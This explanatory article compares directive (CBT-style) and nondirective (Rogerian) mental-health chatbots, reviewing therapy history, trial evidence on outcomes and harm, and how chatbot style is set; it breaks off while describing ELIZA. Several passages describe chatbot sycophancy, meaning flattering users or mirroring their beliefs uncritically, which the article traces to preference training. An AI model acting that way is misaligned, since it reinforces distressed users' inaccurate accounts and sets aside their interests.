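# Directive and Nondirective Mental Health Chatbots: What Their Outcomes Show

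## What directive and nondirective mean in therapy and in a chatbot

Mental health chatbots hold written conversations with people about low mood, anxiety and other psychological problems. They differ in how much they steer the conversation. A directive chatbot chooses the topic, explains the problem, teaches techniques, gives advice or sets tasks. A nondirective chatbot follows the user's lead and does not advise. It mostly asks open questions and offers reflections, replies that restate what the person said or seems to mean without adding a new explanation. Both styles come from psychotherapy between people. Therapists have argued about them since the 1940s, and the disagreement now extends to chatbots.

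### Rogers's nondirective counselling

The American psychologist Carl Rogers developed nondirective counselling in the early 1940s. He later preferred the name client-centred therapy, and many therapists now call it person-centred. Rogers (1946) argued in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy* that most people, if not all, have a drive towards growth strong enough to motivate the whole of therapy, and that the counsellor's job is to create an atmosphere in which that drive can work. On this view, the client knows which concerns to explore, how fast to go and when to stop.

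The counsellor therefore mainly reflects the feeling behind the client's words. Rogers ruled out advice, suggestion, persuasion and interpretation, as well as questioning and reassurance. Nondirective practice has since come to accept open questions, such as "What was that like?" The ban on reassurance matters more for chatbots. A counsellor who tells a client that things are not so bad replaces the client's view with the counsellor's own. For Rogers, acceptance "involves neither approval nor disapproval".

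In the 1950s Rogers condensed the counsellor's part into three core conditions. The counsellor must understand the client's experience from the client's point of view (empathy), accept the client unconditionally (acceptance, or unconditional positive regard), and be a real person instead of acting a role (genuineness, or congruence). A language model can produce sentences that read as empathic and accepting. It is much less clear what genuineness would mean for a program, and Rogers had insisted in 1946 that the method "cannot be a trick or a tool".

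He confidently described a predictable course, from voicing feelings through insight to new choices. He thought the process was the same for a student unhappy in her dormitory, who needed three interviews, and a young man close to a schizophrenic break, who needed thirty. His evidence was clinical experience and a colleague's analysis of how a number of cases unfolded. Neither can show whether those clients would have done as well with another treatment or with none. To his credit, he also printed what is still the plainest objection to the method, from a young minister in training who wondered whether a counsellor who could point to a way out had any right to leave a person helpless.

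### Cognitive behavioural therapy

The psychiatrist Aaron Beck developed cognitive therapy in the 1960s, and therapists later combined it with behavioural techniques to form cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In Beck's theory, people's quick, unexamined interpretations of events, which he called automatic thoughts, shape how they feel and act. Someone who learns to check these thoughts can change both.

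The *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (Young and Beck, 1980) describes a good session for people who grade therapists. The therapist and patient first agree on an agenda of no more than one or two problems, ideally within five minutes. The therapist then asks the patient to treat a troubling thought as a hypothesis and collect evidence about it. In one example, a patient believes they can no longer concentrate on anything. The therapist brings out a newspaper, and the patient predicts they will get through one paragraph of a basketball report, then reads all eight. Near the end of the session, the therapist assigns homework, such as a daily record of thoughts or a schedule of activities. The therapists in a recent trial, *Comparative effectiveness of short-term psychodynamic psychotherapy and cognitive behavioral therapy*, followed much the same outline over 16 weekly sessions and three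 monthly boosters. They typically began each session with a mood score from 0 to 100 and a review of the last week's homework.

This is a directive therapy by any definition. The therapist explains, teaches, assigns work and politely interrupts when the talk drifts. Young and Beck nonetheless devoted much of their manual to restraint. They preferred questions to argument and criticised trainees who behave like a "high pressure salesman". In their example, a patient says "I think I'm just stupid", and the therapist responds by citing the patient's earlier good results, a father's death and depression, then says the patient is probably exaggerating. They also discouraged therapists from supplying an automatic thought that the patient has not mentioned, because a wrong guess leads both of them into a fruitless line of discussion. In the newspaper example, they stressed that the therapist stayed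 neutral about the prediction because the patient's belief is sometimes correct. A chatbot can easily deliver CBT techniques without these safeguards.

Beck's school and Rogers also disagreed about what makes a client independent, and each believed their own method did. Young and Beck wrote that homework "encourages self-control rather than reliance on the therapist". Rogers objected that psychoanalysts who guided their patients at crucial points gave them no practice during sessions in the capacities the analysts hoped to develop.

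### Motivational interviewing

In the 1980s the psychologist William Miller, later joined by Stephen Rollnick, developed motivational interviewing, a method for helping people change harmful drinking and drug use. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, place it between directing, in which the helper solves the problem and tells the person what to do, and following, in which the helper listens sympathetically and goes along. They call this middle approach guiding and compare it to the work of a guide hired by a traveller in a new country, who neither decides the itinerary nor trails behind.

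Motivational interviewing overlaps with both CBT and client-centred therapy, but its founders distinguish it from each. In *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, Miller and Rollnick (2009) observed that CBT generally gives clients something they supposedly lack, such as coping skills or more accurate beliefs, whereas motivational interviewing draws out motives they already have. It differs from client-centred therapy in having a goal. The counsellor listens for "change talk", the client's own arguments for change, and responds selectively to encourage more of it. Rogers detested the idea of rewarding some kinds of client speech over others, but findings published by his student Truax in 1966 suggested that he did this in his own sessions. A purely nondirective style is difficult because clients say far more than a counsellor can reflect, and each choice of what to reflect steers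 the conversation a little.

Motivational interviewing allows practitioners to give advice under certain conditions. The University at Buffalo's *MI Four Tasks* (2024) advises them to ask permission before offering information or suggestions and to emphasise the person's right to choose. This is because of reactance, the resistance people show when they feel their freedom to choose is threatened. According to Miller and Rollnick, telling people they can't do something tends to make them want to do it. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved*, which concerns counsellors who work by text chat, divides motivational interviewing into a relational part, close to Rogers's own style, and a technical part that draws out reasons for change and moves on to planning.

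Because the counsellor leans towards change, the method suits problems such as heavy drinking, where both parties can usually agree which change would be good. For choices the counsellor wants to avoid influencing, such as whether to leave a marriage, Miller and Rollnick instead recommend an even-handed review of the pros and cons.

### Direction of content and direction of process

People who argue about the word "directive" often mean different things by it. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* distinguishes two kinds of directive counselling. One pushes a client towards a particular way of thinking or behaving, and its opposite is support for the client's own choice. The other provides structure, such as information and the teaching of skills, and its opposite is a laissez-faire style, recommended by nobody, that leaves clients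 without guidance.

A related distinction, between directing content and directing process, is more useful for judging chatbots. Directing content means telling people what to think or do, while directing process means telling them what to attend to next or how to go about it. CBT directs both, and Rogers tried to minimise both, but a therapy can direct one without the other.

Emotion-focused therapy, a descendant of Rogers's method, is a clear case of process direction. When clients attack themselves, the therapist may suggest that they move between two chairs, speaking as the critic in one and as the criticized part in the other, but does not say which is right. Elliott, in *Emotion-focused therapy*, describes this as active guidance without lecturing, advice or attempts to fix the problem. In the method of levels, the therapist also directs the process, asking questions that keep the client's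 attention on a conflict between their goals. The reverse combination is common outside therapy. For example, a friend may let someone talk about anything in any order and then tell them to quit their job.

Strict followers of Rogers have not accepted that process direction is harmless. According to Elliott, one of them, Barbara Brodley, objected that even proposing two-chair work violates the client's autonomy. He answers that a therapist who follows without guiding can leave clients going in circles, lost in their usual ways, while one who guides without following undermines the client's capacity to organise their own life. Both points seem fair. The boundary is also less clear than the two terms suggest, because a question can carry content. For example, "What evidence is there against that?" invites an answer but implies that such evidence exists.

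### One message, three replies

Suppose a user writes, "I failed my exam and I'm useless." The table gives one possible reply in each style, sentence by sentence. Several of the labels come from *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), which sorts therapists' turns into ten "moves" by what each turn does, regardless of its grammar.

| Style | Sentence | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CBT | "That sounds like a painful result." | Reflects the feeling |
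| | "When people feel low, one failure can turn into a verdict on the whole person." | Psychoeducation: explains the problem (content) |
| | "What supports the idea that you're useless, and what doesn't fit it?" | Challenge: tests the thought as a hypothesis (process, with some content) |
| | "Could you write down both lists tonight, so we can go through them tomorrow?" | Action planning: sets homework (content and process) |
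| Client-centred | "You failed, and you're left feeling useless." | Simple reflection: restates |
| | "It sounds as if this goes beyond the exam, to what you feel you're worth." | Complex reflection: infers a meaning that the user can correct |
| | "What is that like?" | Open question: invites more on the user's own topic |
| Motivational interviewing | "This hurts partly because passing mattered to you." | Complex reflection that picks out a motive |
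| | "What would you like to be different from here?" | Open question: draws out the user's own goal |
| | "Some things have helped other students after a failed exam; would you like to hear them, or talk about today first?" | Asks permission before advising and offers a choice |
| | "What you do next is up to you." | Affirms the user's freedom to choose |

The CBT reply treats the word "useless" as a claim to check. The client-centred reply treats it as a feeling to understand, and neither confirms nor denies it. The motivational reply focuses on what the user wants instead of addressing the word.

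Each of the three can be criticized on its own terms. The second CBT sentence is close to the salesman's opening, since it assumes that the user feels low and that the thought is a distortion before anyone has checked. Young and Beck had a gentler method. When a patient at their clinic kept calling himself a coward, he and the therapist first agreed on what cowardice would consist of, then examined whether his past fit the word. A chatbot could do the same with "useless."

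The complex reflection about worth is a guess. *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* defines this kind of reflection as one that links the client's latest statement to other facts about their life and emotional state, and that link can be wrong. According to the article *Motivational Interviewing*, any reflection is a hypothesis about what the client means, and even a wrong one can help because clients clarify their thoughts by correcting it. This works only if the person does correct it, and a user who feels low and is inclined to believe the chatbot may simply agree.

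People also differ in which style they want. In the focus groups on digital therapy in *An Integrative Engagement Model of Digital Psychotherapy*, some participants preferred a nondirective provider and others wanted advice. They reported more optimism and engagement when the provider's style matched their preference. One participant, who called herself "desperate for connection", grew frustrated when her therapist suggested ways to cope. The same student might want the client-centred reply on the evening of the result and the CBT reply a week later.

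### How a chatbot gets its style

In a scripted chatbot, people write the replies in advance and arrange them in a decision tree. The program selects the next branch based on the user's menu choice or a classifier's estimate of what the user meant. ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a Rogerian therapist, followed hand-written rules. Woebot and Wysa, two CBT apps, began with scripted replies. The main advantage of scripting is that the designers can read every sentence a user could receive.

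The drawback of a decision tree is its fixed order of events, and human therapists who follow a script have the same problem. Miller and Rollnick describe a trial of their method with drug users in which a highly structured manual required every session to end with a plan for change. About two-thirds of the clients did well. Among the rest, commitment to change fell to zero when planning began. A skilled clinician would have noticed this and dropped the plan, but these therapists kept to the manual. A decision tree has the same weakness unless its designers anticipated the loss of commitment and wrote a branch for it.

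In a generative chatbot, a large language model writes the replies, and the simplest way to set its style is with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The developer might instruct the model to reflect, ask open questions and never advise. Models follow such instructions only loosely. When Baldo and colleagues put the definitions of their ten moves into the system prompt, the models' behaviour hardly changed. When they instead made each move a tool that the model had to call before replying, the average gap between the models' mix of moves and that of human clinicians roughly halved. A developer's description of a chatbot as "person-centred" is therefore weak evidence of how it talks, and one has to read the transcripts to find out.

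Developers can also change the model itself through training. They can train it further on example conversations until it imitates their manner. They can also have people, sometimes with another model standing in for them, rate alternative replies, and then train the model to produce the preferred kind more often. General-purpose models go through both kinds of training before anyone adapts them to mental health, so they already tend to reply in certain ways before they are given therapeutic instructions. Designers can also combine methods. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections* describes a chatbot that generates only the reflections in its conversations.

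### What researchers measure

Most trials measure symptoms by questionnaire. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, including thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27, and clinicians commonly read 10 or more as at least moderate depression. The GAD-7 measures anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21. Neither covers self-acceptance or making one's own choices, which are much of what Rogers hoped to change, so a trial that uses only these questionnaires may miss some of what a nondirective helper achieves.

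To compare results across questionnaires, researchers convert them into an effect size, d:

d = (mean of one group − mean of the other) / standard deviation

If a chatbot group ends a trial with an average PHQ-9 score of 9, a comparison group ends with 12, and the standard deviation is 6, then d is 0.5 in the chatbot's favour. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Interpreting d also depends on the comparison group, because d tends to be larger when a chatbot is compared with a waiting list than with another helpful program. A d that compares one group before and after treatment includes recovery that would have happened without the treatment.

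The working alliance is the bond between client and helper and their agreement on goals and tasks. Clients rate it by questionnaire, usually a version of the Working Alliance Inventory. Researchers have also used these questionnaires with chatbots, though it is uncertain whether people who agree that "we" share a goal mean the same thing about a chatbot as they would about a human helper.

Harm needs its own measures. Trials record adverse events, which are any unfavourable events during treatment, such as worsening symptoms or a suicide attempt, whether or not the treatment caused them. Dependence is reliance on the chatbot that replaces the user's own judgement or other people, or that the user finds hard to stop. Hours of use measure dependence poorly, because a person who completes a CBT thought record every day is a heavy user but may be doing just what the therapy intends. Framing is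 the hardest to measure. It is the account of what the problem is, what causes it and what would count as better.

### Two ways to get the framing wrong

A helper can impose an explanation that doesn't fit the person. A student who failed an exam because of a night job and an illness, for example, may be told that the cause was perfectionism or distorted thinking. Young and Beck, themselves therapists, described ineffective therapists who project attitudes from a theoretical system onto the patient. A fluent chatbot that offers an explanation in its second sentence can do this to many people in the same words.

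A helper can also mirror the user's account uncritically. The student writes that the examiner has always been against them, and the chatbot replies that it must be exhausting to face someone so determined to see them fail. The chatbot has repeated the student's suspicion as if it were fact and made it a little stronger. Rogers's counsellors could use their tone of voice to show that they understood a belief without endorsing it, but a text chatbot can only use words.

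Uncritical mirroring can become sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Baldo and colleagues trace sycophancy to the training that makes models helpful and harmless assistants. The ratings used in training are one likely cause, because people tend to like replies that agree with them. A reply such as "You're not useless, you're brilliant, and that exam was unfair" is sycophantic even though it contradicts the student, because it also flatters them. Sycophancy resembles client-centred therapy on the surface but is not a form of it, because Rogers excluded both approval and reassurance. Miller and Rollnick likewise hold that acceptance does not mean agreement.

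Both directive and nondirective chatbots can be sycophantic or impose an account on the user. A directive chatbot can be sycophantic by drawing up an efficient plan for whatever the user already wanted to do. If a nondirective one reflects back what the student writes about a harsh father but not what they write about the night job, it can impose an account without offering any explanation.

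## Arguments and trials from therapy between people

Rogers and the founders of CBT disagreed about dependence, harm and framing long before anyone built a chatbot for therapy. Their positions imply different predictions about client outcomes. Trials with human therapists have tested some of these predictions fairly well and others hardly at all.

### The predictions

Rogers objected to advice partly because a client who is given the insight and the plan will need the counsellor again when the next problem arrives. Advice on how to live also rests on the counsellor's view of how people ought to live. Rogers held that clients reach more accurate insights themselves than anyone can give them. He also thought the nondirective method was safe, because clients stop exploring a subject once it becomes too painful. If he was right, clients of nondirective therapists should rely on them less, get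 worse less often and leave with their own account of their problem.

His school had some early evidence. Bozarth (2026) recounts a 1950 study by Bergman in which clients tended to stop exploring after the counsellor offered an interpretation and to continue after a reflection. This finding covers only the next minute of conversation, not how those clients were a year later. Avoiding advice also may not prevent dependence. Caracena (1963) called dependency frequent in the early hours of therapy and studied it as an effect of how therapists respond. A client who says "I don't know what I'd do without these sessions" and gets an especially warm reply may learn to say it again, even if the therapist never gives advice.

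Defenders of CBT reply that a therapist becomes unnecessary by teaching the client what the therapist knows. Someone who has learned to test a thought can do it alone, so the gains should last after the sessions stop. Some therapists extend this reasoning to people who are currently well. *Neurocognitive Mechanisms of Preventive Cognitive Therapy as Relapse Prevention* describes a trial of cognitive therapy to prevent another episode in people who had recovered from repeated episodes of depression.

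CBT's defenders also worry about rumination, the habit of repeatedly going over one's distress and its causes. A depressed person may already spend hours a day asking "Why am I like this?", and a counsellor who reflects the question back invites more rumination. Metacognitive therapists, who try to change how people handle their thoughts, think that even CBT may miss the main target. *Metacognitive Therapy versus Cognitive Behaviour Therapy in Adults with Major Depression* tested the hypothesis that a therapy aimed at the "mental control processes" behind depression would do better than CBT. On framing, the directive side can answer that clients already arrive with their own account of the problem. If a student is sure they are useless, a counsellor who never questions that belief leaves it in place.

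Most trials measure symptoms, so they can compare how well the styles relieve depression and, less reliably, how often clients get worse. They provide little direct evidence about dependence. The closest indirect evidence is whether one style's advantage appears or fades after therapy ends, because clients who depended on the therapist should get worse again without one.

### Nondirective therapy in depression trials

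In nondirective supportive therapy, the therapist listens, reflects and encourages without teaching techniques. Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues (2012) pooled 31 studies of it in *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression*. The therapy had an effect of g = 0.58 compared with control groups, where g is the effect size d corrected for small samples. It did slightly worse than other psychological therapies (g = −0.20, 95% confidence interval −0.32 to −0.08), a difference of a little over one point on the PHQ-9.

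The difference disappeared when Cuijpers and colleagues controlled for researcher allegiance, which is researchers' belief that one of the treatments they are testing is superior. Allegiance can bias a trial without anyone cheating. A team that has developed a new therapy wants to show that it does more than provide an hour of kind attention, so it needs a comparison group that receives only the attention. The therapists for that group may then have little training in nondirective work and instructions to avoid anything that might help too much. *The efficacy of individual humanistic experiential therapies for the treatment of depression* points out that trials have often defined counselling poorly and used it as the control for a preferred treatment.

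The 2012 paper also estimated how much different factors contribute to recovery from depression. According to the National Elf Service's *Non-directive supportive therapy is effective for adult depression, according to new meta-analysis*, processes outside therapy accounted for 33.3% of the improvement, nonspecific factors such as attention and support for 49.6%, and specific techniques for 17.1%. The last two figures are in the same ratio as 0.58 and 0.20, so the share for technique appears to be the deficit of nondirective therapy expressed as a percentage. If allegiance explains that deficit, technique's share falls towards zero. These numbers should be treated with caution, as Cuijpers and colleagues advised.

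A larger update, *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024), covers 48 randomised trials with 5,075 participants. Its overall figures are almost the same: 0.53 against control conditions and −0.21 against other therapies. But in the 14 comparisons where nondirective therapy was a treatment in its own right and not a control, the difference from other therapies was only −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07). The update suggests that some of the other trials may have used an "intent-to-fail" version of nondirective therapy.

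A later analysis complicates this explanation, which is convenient for nondirective therapists. In *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025) examined 50 studies comparing humanistic therapies, mostly Rogerian, with other kinds. They rated the allegiance of researchers, therapists, trainers and supervisors, and judged only about half of the humanistic treatments to be serious ones. But allegiance made a statistically significant difference to only two of five outcomes, and they concluded that it mattered less than they had expected.

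Their estimates support the allegiance explanation more than this conclusion suggests. Humanistic therapy's deficit in symptoms at follow-up was about 0.37 in studies with allegiance against it and about 0.16 in the remaining studies. At the end of treatment the figures were about 0.32 and 0.13, although that difference could be due to chance. We would expect this pattern if allegiance produced part of the deficit and the analysis had too few studies to show it reliably. A broader comparison, *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, drew on 240 trials and found that odds ratios were about 1.3 times as large where researchers had an allegiance. The effect was significant for every form of psychotherapy except CBT.

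Schünemann and colleagues also found that, at the end of treatment, humanistic therapies were about 0.56 behind other therapies in studies of anxiety disorders, compared with 0.16 in the other studies. Allegiance doesn't obviously explain this difference. The comparison was exploratory, one of many they tested, but the result makes clinical sense. People with anxiety disorders often avoid what they fear, and a therapist who follows the client's lead may let them keep avoiding it.

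Deciding which trials are fair can itself introduce bias. One group of researchers concluded that the main treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder worked equally well after leaving out most trials of supportive therapy. The critique *Do all psychological treatments really work the same in posttraumatic stress disorder?* points out that another review listed 44 face-to-face comparisons from the same period, while 17 remained in theirs. It calls the exclusions surprising because supportive therapy was a common treatment for the disorder in ordinary practice. Excluding every badly delivered nondirective treatment shows how the method works at its best, but someone choosing a treatment for a clinic may also want to know how it works when ordinary staff deliver it.

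For depression, the remaining disagreement is over a small difference in effectiveness. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression*, which combined 198 studies, found that differences between therapies ranged from absent to small. The largest, an effect size of 0.30, favored interpersonal therapy over supportive therapy. A true disadvantage of between zero and 0.2 for supportive therapy would fit most of this evidence.

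### The PRaCTICED trial

A single trial avoids much of the argument about allegiance if both treatments have trained and willing therapists. *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of person-centred experiential therapy vs. cognitive behavioural therapy* (Barkham, Saxon and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial, called PRaCTICED, in the public psychological therapy service in Sheffield, England. The researchers randomly assigned 510 adults with moderate or severe depression to up to 20 sessions of either person-centred experiential therapy or cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). Eighteen counsellors provided the person-centred therapy, after expert trainers had passed recordings of their work, and 32 therapists provided CBT in Beck's style.

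Barkham and colleagues tested whether person-centred therapy was "non-inferior" to CBT, meaning not worse by an amount that matters. They set that amount in advance at two points on the PHQ-9. Person-centred therapy would pass if the confidence interval for the difference excluded an advantage for CBT of two points or more.

| Measure | 6 months after assignment | 12 months after assignment |
|---|---|---|
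| Adjusted difference on the PHQ-9 | 0.35 points in favour of person-centred therapy | 1.73 points in favour of CBT |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.53 in favour of person-centred therapy to 0.84 in favour of CBT | 0.26 to 3.19 in favour of CBT |
| Patients reliably worse, person-centred therapy | 4 | 6 |
| Patients reliably worse, CBT | 8 | 1 |

Person-centred therapy was noninferior to CBT at six months, when both groups had improved by about six points. It no longer met that standard at 12 months, when CBT was ahead by an effect size of 0.27. CBT's advantage was clearest among severely depressed patients who had attended at least four sessions.

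Patients waited about three months on average for their first session, so the six-month assessment came only roughly three months into therapy. Scores from each patient's last session also showed no significant difference between the groups. CBT's advantage therefore seems to have emerged after treatment. CBT's defenders predict this if patients take skills away with them, but it fits poorly with Rogers's expectation that his clients would be the ones who could cope alone.

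The trial is not conclusive. The 12-month comparison was secondary, and in the main analysis only the PHQ-9 showed a significant difference, though most of the other measures differed in the same direction. The counsellors' sessions scored 39.4 on average for adherence to their method, just under the pass mark of 40, while the CBT therapists scored above theirs. Allegiance to CBT is an unlikely explanation for the result, because the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, a professional body for counsellors, paid for the trial, and the statisticians completed the main clinical analysis without knowing which treatment was which.

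The trial's evidence on harm is inconclusive. More CBT patients had deteriorated at six months and more person-centred patients at 12, but the numbers were so small that a few people could reverse either result. Four person-centred patients and two CBT patients reported at six months that they had made plans to end their lives often or most of the time in the past week, and two in each group reported this at 12 months. Barkham and colleagues had excluded people at elevated risk, so the trial can't show how either style works with the people a chatbot designer would worry about most. They also didn't measure reliance on the therapist, or whose explanation of the depression the patient had come to accept.

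The person-centred treatment was also not purely nondirective. It used techniques from emotion-focused therapy to guide the process, and its counsellors worked more actively with clients' emotions than classical Rogerians do. The trial is therefore better evidence about therapy that omits homework and the testing of thoughts than about therapy that simply follows the client. Its results apply less to a chatbot that only reflects and asks open questions.

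*A brief transdiagnostic group the take control course* (2023) compared brief individual CBT with a group course based on the same theory of conflicting goals as the method of levels. The course was no less effective than CBT at first, with differences of 0.14 on one of the symptom measures and 0.08 on everyday functioning. The 12-month results were inconclusive, so they neither confirm nor contradict the late advantage for CBT in Sheffield.

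### Confrontation, empathy and reflection

The clearest sign that a directive manner can do harm comes from treatment for drinking. *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993) reports a trial that offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up. One group received it from a counsellor who confronted them, another from a client-centred counsellor, and a third had to wait. Overall, drinking fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down for a year. The two styles did not differ in their effect on drinking, but a trial this small could have detected only a large difference.

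The same counsellors delivered both styles, so the trial compared styles rather than counsellors. Miller and Rose report in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* that during sessions, clients in the client-centred condition voiced about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as those in the other condition. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later (r = 0.65).

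This correlation does not prove that confrontation caused the drinking, because counsellors may have argued most with the clients who were least willing to stop. But Miller and Rose also cite work by Patterson and Forgatch, in which clinicians switched between directive and reflective styles within a session, and clients resisted more when the style was directive. Together these studies make it likely that pressure produces resistance. It is less certain that resistance in the session leads to drinking a year later.

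None of this counts against teaching patients skills. Young and Beck had warned CBT therapists against arguing with patients, and in an older trial a directive treatment seemed to work better when delivered with empathy, the quality Rogers cared about most. Miller trained nine counsellors to deliver a behavioural programme for problem drinkers, and supervisors ranked them by how much empathy they showed. Clients of higher-ranked counsellors tended to drink less. The correlation between ranking and drinking was 0.82 at six months and 0.51 at two years, though figures based on nine counsellors are imprecise.

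*Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, 2023) reports a meta-analysis of 43 samples that found virtually no relation between the presence of empathic reflections and how well therapy worked. Support for reflecting change talk and for summaries was weak and not statistically significant. Elliott argues that a reflection's value depends on whether the client had offered something to respond to and whether the therapist adjusts when the client says the reflection isn't quite right. A program could therefore produce a reflection on every turn, which is easy to count, and still lack these other parts of empathy.

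### Matching the style to the person

People may also differ widely in how they react to direction, which averages can hide. The psychologist Larry Beutler has long argued that therapists should be less directive with clients high in reactance. *Adapting psychotherapy to patient reactance level* (Beutler, Edwards and Someah, 2018) pooled 13 controlled studies with 1,208 patients. Highly reactant patients did better with reflective, nondirective therapists, and patients low in reactance did better with directive ones, though to a lesser degree. The effect size was 0.79.

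This number measures how much better patients do when the therapist's directiveness suits them, not how much better one therapy is than another, so the two styles could still be equally effective on average. It is also remarkably large compared with the differences between whole treatments for depression, which are 0.3 or less.

An earlier version of the analysis gives reasons to doubt the size of the effect. *Resistance/Reactance Level* (Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, 2011) reported an effect size of 0.82 from 12 comparisons with about 1,100 patients. In the paper's ideal study, patients would complete a reactance questionnaire before therapy and outside raters would score how directive each therapist was. Researchers measured both reactance and directiveness directly in only four of the 12 comparisons. In the others, they mostly inferred directiveness from the type of therapy, and in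 two they also inferred reactance from a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder.

More than half the patients come from publications by Karno and Longabaugh that draw on Project MATCH, a large American alcohol treatment trial, so some patients may be counted more than once. The confidence intervals are also suspiciously narrow. For a study of 46 patients with an effect of 1.40, Beutler and colleagues give an interval of 1.18 to 1.61, but a sample that small would normally produce one about three times as wide.

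Research on client preference, a related idea, offers a more believable benchmark. *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (2018) combined 53 studies with over 16,000 clients and found that people who received the therapy or conditions they preferred had better outcomes, with an effect size of 0.28, and were less likely to drop out. Matching by reactance may well help too, but its true benefit is probably closer to 0.28 than to 0.79.

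### Whether a nondirective helper is neutral

Rogers's argument about values assumes that a counsellor who gives no advice does not influence the client's views. Charles Truax, his former student, tested this assumption in *Reinforcement and Nonreinforcement in Rogerian Psychotherapy* (1966), using excerpts from a single long and successful case that Rogers had treated. Clinicians rated nine kinds of client behaviour in the excerpts, and how empathic, warm and directive Rogers was. If Rogers had accepted everything equally, his manner should not have varied with what the client said.

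Rogers responded selectively to five of the nine client behaviours. He tended to respond more favourably when the client showed insight, worked on the problem, drew distinctions among feelings or talked in a style like his own, and less favourably when the client was vague. Over the course of therapy, four of these five behaviours changed in the direction his responses encouraged. Three of the other four showed no such change.

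Behaviourists could already explain Truax's findings as reinforcement. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 19* (2023), Skinner mentions several experiments in which an interviewer shaped what people said by "very slight reinforcements and punishments". Truax's evidence is weaker than an experiment, because it comes from one client and nobody varied Rogers's behaviour on purpose. Clients who are getting better may become clearer and more insightful anyway. It is also easier to show empathy towards a clear statement than a vague one, so Rogers may have responded selectively partly because he understood some statements better, not because he approved of them.

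In *Changes in Some Moral Values Following Psychotherapy* (1955), David Rosenthal questioned 12 patients about sex, aggression and authority before and after treatment. Those who improved tended to have moved towards their therapists' values, and the others tended to have moved away. The study was small, and its results have more than one possible explanation. Patients may adopt the values of a therapist who has helped them, or the people judging improvement may partly count agreement with their own values as improvement. Rosenthal also did not compare directive with nondirective therapists, so his results can't show whether avoiding advice reduces this shift towards the therapist's values.

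These findings are enough to reject the strong claim that a nondirective helper is neutral. Rogers seems to have accepted this, since a psychology textbook from Macmillan notes his concession that nobody can be totally nondirective. The findings are still consistent with a more modest claim, that a nondirective helper limits a client's conclusions less than one who gives advice. Most of what Truax found Rogers encouraging was a way of talking, such as being specific and staying with the problem, and a client could do all of it and still reach a conclusion that Rogers disliked. Advice to leave a job or a marriage steers the client toward a particular conclusion.

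A nondirective style may impose less on clients than a directive one, but what it does impose may be harder to detect. Clients can recognise advice and refuse it, but they are much less likely to notice that a counsellor sounds slightly warmer when they talk about their childhood than when they talk about their rent. Motivational interviewing is more transparent about this influence, because its founders state which kind of client talk they reinforce.

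### What may not carry over to a chatbot

Part of the argument for each style depends on the therapist's time being limited. Rogers let clients decide how often to come and when to stop, but an adult client might get no more than an hour per session, and the counsellor would accept the wish for more time without granting it. Clients also had to manage without the counsellor between appointments. A chatbot that is available at any hour removes these limits, and Rogers's confidence that clients can judge how much help they need was never tested under those conditions.

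The same change affects CBT. Homework is supposed to build independence because the patient does it alone and reports back. If the chatbot suggests the evidence and words the balanced conclusion while the user fills in the thought record, the user may finish every exercise without learning to do one unaided. CBT's late advantage in Sheffield came from patients who saw a human therapist and practised between sessions, and it may depend on patients doing that practice themselves.

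Reflection also has a different effect when it comes from a chatbot that tends to agree. In the case that Truax analysed, Rogers responded warmly to a client who was working something out. A model whose training favours replies that people like may respond most warmly to whatever the user already believes. The same slight reinforcement would then strengthen the user's first account of the problem instead of helping them revise it.

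Findings on the working alliance may transfer better to chatbots. Fluckiger (2018) reports that the alliance correlated with outcome at 0.278 in face-to-face therapy and 0.275 in therapy over the internet, so the bond does not seem to depend on meeting in person. However, internet therapy usually involves a human therapist, and the correlation does not show how much of the bond results from getting better.

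Reactance is the hardest to predict, because a program that users can close at any moment may not seem to threaten their freedom much. If so, users may accept advice from a chatbot that they would have resisted from a counsellor. That would remove one of the main practical arguments for a nondirective style and some of the protection that resistance gives people against bad advice.

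## Trials that compared chatbots of different styles

A trial can compare conversational styles directly only if both groups talk to a chatbot. Many trials put the comparison group on a waiting list or give them something to read. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of studies with university students, includes studies of both these kinds and some that compare two chatbots. Trials that compare two chatbots are mostly small, and the chatbots usually differ in more than style.

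### ELIZA and MYLO

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA in 1966. The program searches the user's sentence for keywords and picks the highest-ranked one. It uses that keyword's patterns to split the sentence into parts, then uses the keyword's templates to build a reply from them. ELIZA also swaps pronouns, so "my" becomes "your". If it finds no keyword, it uses an all-purpose prompt such as "Please go on" or returns to something the user said earlier.

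*Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018) reprints part of Weizenbaum's sample conversation with ELIZA. A user types that her boyfriend made her come here, and ELIZA replies, "Your boyfriend made you come here?" When she types that she is unhappy, the program inserts "unhappy" into a stock question and asks whether coming here will help her not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum chose to imitate a Rogerian therapist because a therapist of that kind can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

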